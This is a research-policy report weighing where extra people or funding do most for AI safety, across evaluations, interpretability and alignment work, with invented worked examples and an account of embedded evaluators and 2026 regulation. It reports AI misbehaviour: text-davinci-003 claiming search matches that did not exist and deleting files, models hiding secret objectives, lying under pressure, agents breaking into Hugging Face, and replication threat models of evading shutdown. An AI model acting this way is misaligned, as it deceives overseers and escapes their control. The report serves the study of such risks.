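# Evaluations, interpretability or alignment research: where an extra person or dollar does most for AI safety

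## What is being compared, and what does marginal value mean?

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because the systems act in ways their developers did not intend. Much of the technical work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. This report compares three kinds of work. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, run to inform a decision about the model. Interpretability research studies or uses a model's internal computations to explain, predict or change its behaviour. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them.

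Researchers and funders disagree about whether evaluations, interpretability or alignment research reduces risk most when it gets one more person or dollar. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study of research priorities led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists uncertainty on this point among the field's bottlenecks, alongside shortages of money and skilled researchers. Part of the difficulty is that an area's importance is separate from the value of adding to it, so a more important area can benefit less from an extra person or dollar than a less important one.

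### One project of each kind

Test suites for dangerous capabilities are a familiar kind of evaluation. *FUSE* (2026) presents one that defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to help someone with ordinary access and harmful intent move toward a harmful outcome. That path has three stages: acquiring hazardous knowledge, getting past the model's refusals, and obtaining instructions that someone could act on. Earlier benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) each cover one stage, with their own models and scoring scales, so a regulator cannot combine the results. In one FUSE evaluation, the correlations between the three measures ranged only from 0.33 to 0.56, so a model's score on one stage is a weak guide to its score on another. The suite does not cover agents that work on their own for long periods, coordination between several agents, or physical action.

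Probes are a good example of interpretability work. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the simplest way to read them, which is to record one layer's activations for many inputs and train a linear classifier to predict some property of the input from them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, did this at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe in their setup multiplies the activations by learned weights and averages the results over the prompt to get a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene. Because Gemini has already computed the activations, the probe costs very little to run. Their best probes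 did about as well as a second language model reading the same prompts, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, and even the improved versions did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Google nonetheless used the findings when it put probes into the public version of Gemini.

In alignment research, one example is the training method that Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested in *Spilling the Beans*, which is meant to make a model honest about its own goals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues in which the model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says truthfully whether its answer was correct. They then gave the model a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even where these cost far more, and told it to keep the objective secret.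 When questioned, the original model always denied having a hidden objective, while the trained model reliably admitted it. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The training did not make the model any less likely to carry out the hidden objective.

Evaluations can be further divided into capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and propensity evaluations, which measure what it tends to do when it could act otherwise. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) is a propensity evaluation that tests whether models lie under pressure, separately from whether they know the facts. Most leading models scored well on ordinary truthfulness tests but still had a substantial tendency to lie when pressed. The labels do not always fit. For example, *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for evaluation awareness (a model's recognition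 that it is being tested), sorts 29 existing benchmarks into capability and alignment tests, and classifies a test of weapons knowledge as an alignment test.

Evaluation tooling is the software, task sets and infrastructure people use to build, run and analyse evaluations. FUSE includes both tooling, in its shared protocol and scoring scale, and evaluation output, in its scores for particular models. The value of a single evaluation lies in informing decisions about the models it covers, whereas a tool is worth more the more evaluations people run with it, and less if someone else was about to release a similar one.

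The three kinds of work also overlap. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built five test settings in which models lie, then tried a range of remedies. Fine-tuning on general honesty data raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. Truth probes, which read a model's activations for signs that it is lying, did worse than simpler methods. The test settings are evaluation tooling, the probes are interpretability and the fine-tuning is alignment research. Similarly, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses interpretability to support evaluation by training probes to separate testing contexts from deployment contexts. It is therefore safer to compare specific projects, classified by their main result, than whole fields.

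### Marginal, average and counterfactual value

The average value of work in an area is the total benefit divided by the number of people who produced it. The marginal value is what one more unit of work would add, given what people are already doing. In an example from the Effective Altruism Concepts glossary entry *Thinking at the margin*, 1,000 people have each produced 10 units of value in an area, and the next person would produce 5. The average would still be almost 10 with that person included, but someone deciding whether to join should look at the 5 units they would add.

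Counterfactual value is the difference between what happens if a person does the work and what would have happened otherwise. The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she hadn't taken the job, someone else would probably have taken it and saved many of the same patients, so her counterfactual contribution is smaller than 100 lives. Counterfactual value can also be negative. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives a patient but damages his spine, when the paramedics would have revived him without the injury. A research project can have negative counterfactual value in the same way if it discourages someone else from starting a better version.

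Marginal value is easy to confuse with counterfactual value. People usually estimate marginal value by holding everyone else's work fixed, whereas counterfactual value also depends on how that work would have changed in response. A new test suite might fill a gap today, and so have high estimated marginal value, yet have almost no counterfactual value because another group would have published an equivalent suite three months later.

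### Why an important area can have low marginal value

The usual tool for estimating marginal value across areas has three factors. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt put it in quantitative form in late 2014. EA Forum's *ITN framework* gives his definitions:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
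- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three cancels the middle terms and leaves good done per extra person or dollar. A more important problem can have a lower marginal value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving problem A would be worth 1,000 units and 2,000 people work on it, while solving problem B would be worth 300 units and 100 people work on it. In both, a 1% increase in staff solves another 0.1% of the problem. One more person increases A's staff by 0.05%, which solves 0.005% of the problem and yields 0.05 units. One more person increases B's staff by 1%, which solves 0.1% of the problem and yields 0.3 units, six times as much, although A is more than three times as important.

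This result comes from diminishing returns, since people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* treats logarithmic returns as the most likely pattern, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same additional share of the problem. If the solved share grows as k × ln(r) with resources r, and solving the whole problem is worth I, the next unit adds about I × k / r. Doubling the number of people in the area therefore halves the value of the next one. The article's example is mass immunisation of children, which is extremely effective. Governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor.

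Not everyone gives the three factors the same weight. *Against neglectedness* criticizes 80,000 Hours for overemphasizing the third, and *Evaluation frameworks* treats the scheme as a useful guide that does not fully capture what people want to know, which is the true marginal impact of their effort. 80,000 Hours itself accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the area for bad reasons. If researchers avoid a problem because it is hopeless, its neglect does not make it an opportunity. The framework also assumes diminishing returns, which may not have set in yet in a very small area.

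How the options are defined can determine which one ranks highest. 80,000 Hours points out that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, will look better than a broad one, such as global health. "Probes for detecting misuse" has the same advantage over "interpretability". The time limit also affects the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts whether solving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They also asked whether an additional $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress, and multiplied the two ratings. They acknowledge that this puts longer-term research at a disadvantage. They did not ask directly about neglectedness. The fixed sum partly accounts for it, since $10 million goes further in a small area than in a crowded one, but neither question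 covers whether someone else would fund the same work anyway.

### A formula for comparing projects

That missing question can have its own term. For a single project:

**value = p × b × (1 − s) − h**

p is the chance that the project produces a usable result, and b is the benefit if people use it. The replacement share, s, is the fraction of that benefit that others would have produced in time without the project. h is the harm from side effects, such as faster development of more capable AI systems. How crowded an area is today gives some evidence about s, but s depends on what others will do next. For example, Skade (2026) argues in *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* that AI companies would pay for commercially useful safety work anyway, which amounts to setting s close to 1 for such work.

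The numbers below are invented, with h = 0 throughout, and b is measured in units of the evaluation tool's benefit.

| Project | p | b | s | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation tool, high replacement | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Interpretability project | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Evaluation tool, lower replacement | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.48 |

If s for the tool is 0.9, the interpretability project is worth nearly four times as much as the tool. If s for the tool falls to 0.4, the ranking reverses. The two are equal at s = 0.625, where 0.8 × (1 − s) = 0.30. Before adjusting for replacement, the tool is worth more, at 0.8 against 0.6, so in this example it ranks lower only if others would do most of the work on it anyway.

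Errors in s also matter much more when s is high. Lowering s from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the tool's value, while lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the value by only a sixth. Someone who believes that companies would build nearly everything therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of s. The other inputs matter too. If the interpretability project's chance of success is 0.1 instead of 0.2, its value drops to 0.15, and the tool is worth more at any s below about 0.81.

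The formula treats projects as independent, but often they are not. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of a donor who gives $1 million after one organisation persuades her to pledge and another points her to the charities. Had she not found these charities, she would have given to an ineffective one. The donor and both organisations were all necessary, so each can claim the whole benefit, and their claims add up to three times what the gift achieved. Safety research projects can depend on each other in a similar way. In *Did you lie?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving examined models that researchers had trained to lie as test cases for lie detectors. They found that many of these models could not be shown to believe the opposite of what they said. That makes earlier lie-detection results hard to interpret, whether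 good or bad, and means the benefit of a lie detector depends partly on somebody else's test cases.

The formula also gives a failed project a value of zero, although people can learn from it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained lie detectors that barely beat simple prompting on unfamiliar cases. They published the result and released their datasets, so the next team can avoid the same approach or try to fix it. The value left out can be large for projects that are unlikely to succeed. The interpretability project in the table fails four times in five, so if the lesson from a failure is worth 0.1, counting it adds 0.08 to the project's value before any discount for replacement. That is equal to the evaluation tool's whole value at s = 0.9.

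Finally, b depends on which risks a person thinks matter, and the number alone doesn't show this. Someone worried mainly about criminals using chatbots to plan attacks may give a suite like *FUSE* a high b, while someone worried mainly about AI systems escaping human control may give it a low one because it does not test long-running autonomous agents. They can agree on p, s and h and still rank the same projects differently.

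## How does an evaluation reduce risk, and has it changed decisions?

An evaluation can reduce risk only if someone acts differently because of it, such as by delaying a release, adding a safeguard or passing a law. Some critics accept that evaluations reveal real dangers but argue that building more of them adds little, because AI companies can ignore the results. Their argument implies that b in the formula above, the benefit of a project if people use it, is close to zero for evaluations.

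### From threat model to decision

In 2023, researchers working on some of the first tests for dangerous capabilities described two likely ways a company could come to release a catastrophically dangerous AI system. Its leaders might wrongly believe the system was safe, or they might know it was risky but expect a competitor to do something just as dangerous if they held back. A reliable test would correct the mistaken belief. It could also ease the competitive pressure if companies agreed in advance to add specific protections once a model reached a certain test result.

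The same researchers followed these steps in their work on autonomous replication. They began with a threat model, a description of how a system could cause harm. In theirs, a model copies itself to new servers, obtains money and evades attempts to shut it down. They chose it because many accounts of how AI systems could escape human control include such a stage. They then turned the threat into tasks, such as setting up a server, writing a convincing phishing message and improving the software that lets the model use a computer. The threshold was whether a model could complete the whole sequence, including after further training to do so.

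The researchers asked one model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, to change its own software so that it would see how much more text it could take in. The model split the job into reasonable parts and searched the file for the relevant code. The search returned nothing, but the model reported matches anyway and summarized them. It also tended to delete the files on the server it was running on. The model had attempted the task, and the researchers concluded that only its lack of ability kept it from being dangerous in this way. For a more capable model, the case for safety has to rest on what the model tends to do, which is harder to test.

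Every step depends on assumptions that may be false. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) name three of the main assumptions, which are that the threat models cover all the important ways a system could cause harm, that the test tasks represent the real danger well, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. If the last assumption is false, a model can score below the threshold because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulation to make developers state and justify such assumptions.

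OpenAI's August update on its GPT-5.6 models says that the company runs capability tests at the highest reasoning effort, to estimate the most that a model can do. It runs safety tests at the lowest settings it offers, because most people use the models that way. OpenAI also used test results to choose safeguards. Neither model in the update reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI applied the same safeguards that it had already described for GPT-5.6.

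A company can do all of this alone. The case for outside evaluators needs more steps, and *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) is one of the fullest statements of it. It was published by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and other dangers. Apollo expects evaluations to reduce risk directly by identifying dangerous systems before they gain internet access or reach the public. A test doesn't have to find every flaw to be worthwhile.

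It also predicts several indirect effects. Reliable tests would let researchers try an alignment technique, see whether it worked and try again, instead of having to get it right the first time. Striking results could persuade policymakers to regulate. A company that knows an audit is coming may become more careful in advance, so the audit can change the company's decisions even if it finds no problems.

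Apollo Research acknowledged that the direct route depends on regulation. It assumed that regulation would require independent outside audits and action when the results were worrying, and it wrote that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to be sure of improving safety. The indirect routes depend less on the law, since evidence can persuade people who have no duty to respond to it, but they are much harder to measure.

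### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies develop 1,000 models and 10% of them are too dangerous to release. A test flags 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Developers hold back half of the flagged models.

The test detects 70 of the 100 dangerous models, and the developers hold back 35 of those, or 3.5% of all models. The test also gives false alarms for 90 of the 900 safe models, and the developers hold back 45 of those, or 4.5% of all models. They therefore hold back more safe models than dangerous ones, even though the test is fairly accurate.

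| Test and response | Dangerous models held back | Safe models held back | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 70%, developers act on half the alarms | 35 | 45 | 65 |
| Detects 90%, developers act on half the alarms | 45 | 45 | 55 |
| Detects 70%, developers act on every alarm | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| Detects 90%, developers act on no alarms | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A test has no direct effect if nobody acts on it, and the value of better detection is proportional to the share of alarms that developers act on. Out of 100 dangerous models, raising detection from 70% to 90% stops 10 more when developers act on half of the alarms, but only one more when they act on 5%. If detection stayed at 70%, persuading developers to act on every alarm instead of half would stop 35 more, but would also hold back twice as many safe models. Someone who wants to improve an evaluation therefore needs to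 know whether detection or response limits its effect more.

People have less reason to act on alarms that are usually false. In the example, 70 of the 160 alarms are genuine, or 44%. If only 1% of models were dangerous, there would be 7 genuine alarms and 99 false ones, and a developer could reasonably ignore most of them. Better tools can help. With 10% of models dangerous, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 2% leaves 18 false alarms and 70 genuine ones, so about 80% of alarms are genuine. That makes it harder for a company to dismiss an alarm as a mistake.

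The example also shows what an outside test adds to a company's own. Suppose an outside group runs an equally good test after the company has run the one above. If the two tests make independent errors, the outside test should detect 21 of the 30 dangerous models that the company missed, and developers who act on half of the alarms would hold back 10 or 11 of them. If the outside test misses the same models as the company's, it detects none of the 30. Apollo Research recommends uncorrelated methods for this reason. An outside group that repeats the company's tests can confirm the company's results, but it will probably find few new dangers.

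In practice, a developer has more than two options, and might release a model with extra monitoring or only to certain customers. The example also leaves out the indirect effects. A regulator might read the results and change the rules for the next 1,000 models, so the zero in the last row doesn't mean that the test was worthless.

### What makes an evaluation likely to matter

Safety researchers have discussed four criteria for judging a proposed evaluation since 2024, and many proposals fail all of them. First, the evaluation should measure something that people can study rigorously, with a design simple enough for outsiders to see that the testers did not rig it to get the answer they wanted. Second, it should be informative over a wide range of ability, since a test with a single pass mark is informative only briefly, around the time models reach it. Third, it should measure something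 that clearly worries people who are not already convinced of the danger. Fourth, it should motivate a useful response, so the people building it should know what they want someone to do with the result.

OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement measure how far a model could speed up or take over AI development. They do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

Rigour is the hardest criterion for evaluations to meet. How much a model speeds up research depends on the company's computing power, its staff and how it organises their work, and a test of the model alone captures little of this. The autonomous replication tests were also hard to make rigorous, because people had to judge whether the model had completed some of the tasks. They also had to invent a scam victim's replies, since the researchers could not let the model defraud anyone. Such judgements make it easier for a company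 to dispute a result it dislikes.

A threshold such as High gives little information by itself, because "below High" covers both a model that can barely write code and one just short of the threshold. The underlying scores may be more useful, particularly if OpenAI measures successive models the same way and can see how quickly they are approaching the threshold.

Researchers disagree about the third criterion. Some think automated AI research mainly worries people who already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, whereas hacking and deception worry almost everyone. Others think many people dismiss such a catastrophe as science fiction, but would stop doing so if AI systems were visibly building their successors. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a recent report on how Anthropic was using AI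 to considerably speed up model development raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own. This gives the second view some support, but the concern was among people in the field, so it is weaker evidence about everyone else.

The evaluation does well on the last criterion because OpenAI ties its choice of safeguards to the threshold. But the company sets both the threshold and the response, and can change either.

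The criteria come with a warning that model releases, demonstrations and accidents will probably prompt more action than evaluations do. The events of 2026 largely support this.

### The objection that nobody has to act

In 2024 a critic who works on AI policy made the simplest form of the objection, arguing that no external evaluation had ever forced a company to block, postpone or constrain the release of a model. A longer critique in 2026 repeated the claim and added that the plan to reduce risk through evaluations depends on regulation that does not exist. On this view, evaluation groups also take people and money that could have gone into campaigning for such regulation, which would mean the groups do more harm than good.

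The same critique also argues that, because experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, companies should have to show that their work is safe before they continue. Under outside evaluations, by contrast, a company usually continues unless somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute describes its evaluations as less than a full assessment of safety and does not certify systems as safe. Critics also question how independent evaluators are of the companies whose models they test.

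Leicht adds in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluations without consequences can make later ones less effective. He discusses OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, and describes a pattern in which companies published worrying results about a new model but released it as planned. Each time this happens, people get more used to doing nothing. Opponents of regulation can later point out that evaluators worried about an earlier model that turned out to be harmless.

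Leicht thinks this leaves evaluators with two ways to read their results. If the results show that current models are seriously dangerous, evaluators should be demanding that companies stop. If they only show where the technology is heading, as he believes, releasing the models was acceptable, and presenting the results in an alarming way damages evaluators' credibility. He also says that people who are already worried and sceptics both find support for their views in the same finding. When a model schemes after testers prompt it to, the first group sees a dangerous capability, while sceptics answer that the testers told it to scheme.

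His remedy is to attach a recommendation to each evaluation, ranging from "do not release" to "release without limits", and to state whether the result concerns the present model or future ones. The evaluators could write the recommendation, or another body could write it after combining several results. This would cost little compared with building a new test suite. It would also create a record of which warnings were right, and it might lead developers to act on a larger share of warnings.

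Defenders of evaluations reply that regulation does exist, citing the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI framework law. This answers only part of the objection. A law can require a company to test a model, to publish the results, or to withhold the model if it fails, but only the last requirement forces a decision. When Leicht wrote his essay, no jurisdiction required a new model to achieve particular results before release.

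Another reply is that useful regulation is hard to pass until someone knows how to carry it out. If competent evaluators and tested methods already exist, a legislature can require their use. Defenders compare this with drug regulation in the United States, where a regulator had existed for decades before a drug disaster created the political pressure for a 1962 law. That law required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked. Evaluation work could similarly be valuable if it is ready when an accident makes politicians want to act, even if no company changes its plans before then.

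The significance of an absence of blocked releases also depends on how many releases should have been blocked by now. Suppose outside groups had properly evaluated 20 models, each with a 1% chance of being too dangerous to release. There would be an 82% chance that none was too dangerous, so the absence would be weak evidence of how companies would respond to a real danger. If each model had a 10% chance, the probability that none was too dangerous would fall to 12%, and the absence would be much more troubling. Critics who think current models are already very dangerous therefore have more reason to draw conclusions from the record than those who, like Leicht, think the danger lies mostly ahead.

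At least one critic, who made the 2024 claim, has partly changed his mind. He now leads an organisation that conducts evaluations for the EU AI Act because he thinks the Act gives evaluations legal force, "at least on paper".

### Decisions that followed a company's own tests

The record since then looks different for evaluations that companies run themselves. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had classed its GPT-6 Astra model as the first to cross the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised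 to do.

These cases are evidence that evaluations can change decisions. The Astra result led to restrictions on who could use a capability. The GPT-6.1 Astra result led to the loss of a planned product release, which is expensive for a company in a competitive market. Both cases are consistent with the narrower claim about external evaluations, because the decisions followed the company's own process and neither appears to have been legally required.

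It is also hard to know how much credit the tests deserve. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the incident had put OpenAI under heavy pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California later sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general counted the incident among 80 that showed a "loss of control". A company in this position might have taken a bad test result more seriously than it would have a year earlier. The example above assumes a fixed rate of action, but the rate can change quickly after an accident.

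This suggests that someone choosing where to work can influence decisions more directly by building tests inside an AI company. But much of that work may be work that another hire would have done anyway.

### What outside evaluators have gained

External evaluators had less influence over release decisions, partly because of when and how they worked. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims, guard against blind spots and make risks more transparent. Under this description, the company considers the assessments as evidence but does not commit to following them.

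*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside assessments use only public information and products. When developers do share confidential information, they can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. To make clear how much an audit can establish, Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is yet feasible. They recommend that the leading companies aim for the second-lowest level in the near term, where auditors would see more confidential information and assess the whole organisation.

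Testing only the finished model is another weakness. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), no test of a final version could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that no test of the model will reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it. In the worked example's terms, these tests can have a detection rate near zero for some dangers, so they would barely reduce those risks even if everyone were willing to act on the results.

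Outside evaluators began to gain more access in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

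OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out for four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
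- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. A second assessment will cover OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a research organisation, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it wants to find out how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.
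- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internal computations of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Several of these projects look for what the company's tests would miss, and the worked example suggests that outside work adds most there. The conditions limit what the assessors can find out and report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

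Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms on publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access that Altman had promised.

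CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, before the programme began, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. If employees become afraid to speak to evaluators, formal access will be less useful than it appears.

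So far, these arrangements mostly give outsiders a better chance of noticing a danger and telling the public, while the company still decides whether to train or release the model. An accident prompted them more than a test result did. But they do support the argument that evaluators should be ready in advance. Anthropic could give METR access within about a month of Amodei's promise partly because METR had already spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, and the promise would have been much harder to keep if no such organisation had existed.

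### Legal duties and public promises

The strongest legal basis for outside evaluation is in the European Union. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 adds independent external evaluations in most cases. Companies that sign the code also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This connects evaluation results to a decision, but the companies set the criteria themselves. They can also decline to sign the code and show another way that they comply with the Act.

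In the United States, the main commitment is the White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. It encourages them to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but CNBC notes that it did not specify who would pay, how much access evaluators would have or whom they would report to. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor's warnings would break a public promise but no law.

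## Would AI companies build the evaluation tools anyway?

Laws and public promises give AI companies more reason to test their models, and therefore to build the tests themselves. Someone outside a company who writes evaluation software may be doing work the company was about to pay for. *What's the deal with evals*, a sceptical post about why funders like evaluations, repeats an old maxim: "never ask a philanthropist for something capitalism gives you for free". For each proposed evaluation, its author wants a strong case that companies would not create it by default.

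The full argument has four steps:

1. AI companies need evaluations to improve their products, protect their reputations and comply with the law.
2. They pay for evaluations until another dollar spent on them brings in no more than a dollar spent on something else.
3. If outsiders supply the same kind of evaluation, companies reduce their own spending by about as much.
4. Outside work of this kind therefore adds little safety.

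In the formula for comparing projects, this means s, the replacement share, is close to 1. Few people doubt that companies need evaluations. The rest of the argument depends on how companies decide what to spend and whether their tests can replace an outsider's.

### The commercial equilibrium

The second and third steps come from a simplified model by Skade, a former alignment researcher who has since worked on AI governance and advocacy. In his model, companies invest in safety because it improves their brand and prevents harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. They keep investing until another dollar spent on safety brings the same commercial benefit as another dollar spent on making AI more capable. "The AGI Race and Existential Risk", from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, models a similar trade-off, in which companies cannot spend the same resources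 on both speed and safety.

An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to replacement. Suppose that q million dollars of evaluations is worth 20 × ln(q) million dollars to a company, and that each dollar it spends on capabilities returns $2. Another dollar of evaluations then returns 20/q dollars. The two returns are equal at q = 10, so the company buys $10 million of evaluations. If a charity publishes $1 million of equivalent tests, the company buys only $9 million of its own and moves the other $1 million into capabilities, so the total amount of testing stays the same.

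Skade counts that transfer as a small additional harm. Public work can free up money at every company that uses it. He does not think this matters much now, because companies' safety budgets are small.

The calculation assumes that the charity supplies the same thing the company would have bought. If new software instead halves the cost of an evaluation, the company in this example still spends $10 million, because the return on its last dollar is the same as before, but it gets twice as many evaluations.

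The company might have built that tool too. Doubling the amount of testing is worth 20 × ln(2), or about $13.9 million, to it. Since it expects $2 back for each dollar it spends, it would pay up to about $6.9 million. It would therefore build a $5 million tool but not a $10 million one, even if five similar companies would together gain almost $70 million from it. Each company also has a reason to wait for another to pay for shared software. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find a similar incentive to wait, though their model covers when companies release AI systems rather than who builds tests. In it, a company may delay to learn from its rivals' experiments.

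Skade also limits his own conclusion. He does not consider safety jobs at AI companies useless, because he wants people who care about catastrophic risk to do the work. Others might aim for whatever safety score looks good and hide a problem instead of fixing it. Nor does he think that funders have lost much by ignoring replacement so far, since companies had little commercial reason to do the relevant work until recently. The Hugging Face incident strengthened that reason. He now advises caution about funding anything that an AI company might produce itself within a couple of months. (He has a separate concern, that safety work can suppress warning signs, which is about harm rather than replacement.)

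### Tests for rare catastrophes

A company has a good commercial reason to test for failures its customers will notice. Its reason to test for a rare catastrophe is weaker, because most of the damage would fall on other people and the company can lose no more than it is worth.

Suppose a test reduces the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. The expected benefit to society is $100 million. If the company responsible is worth $500 billion, its own expected benefit is at most $5 million. If it requires the same return of $2 per dollar, it would spend up to $2.5 million on the test, although society would gain from spending many times more.

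Companies do still consider catastrophic risks. In a discussion about safety teams at AI companies, one researcher pointed out that a company has a clear commercial incentive to prevent its AI from causing bioterrorism. OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra because of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which is further evidence that companies test for more than product quality. Based on the numbers, companies seem likely to do too little of this testing, but the size of the shortfall is harder to estimate.

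When Open Philanthropy invited proposals for work on capability evaluations, due in April 2025, it wrote that the existing tests for catastrophic risks were inadequate. Cybench, for example, is a set of hacking exercises, the hardest of which take people days, but it does not test whether a model can find the most valuable unknown flaws in real software. Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. It also saw gaps in the science of evaluation, such as predicting how much new tools or further training will improve a model's performance.

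The grants were to range from $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. Some benchmarks from an earlier round, which began in November 2023, were already being used to test advanced models before release. The British and American government institutes used Cybench, the biology benchmark LAB-Bench and tasks from METR to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. So outside tests reached important users, though companies might have developed equivalents later. Open Philanthropy wrote its assessment before the incidents of 2026, and the gaps may have narrowed as companies became more worried about security.

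A company's replacement can also be worse than the test it replaces. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reports that EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI systems for others, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished flaws in software. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One leading AI company dismissed the problem and said its model could simply search the open internet for new flaws. That might produce a score for much less money, but it could also put real systems at risk.

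### Private tools and public ones

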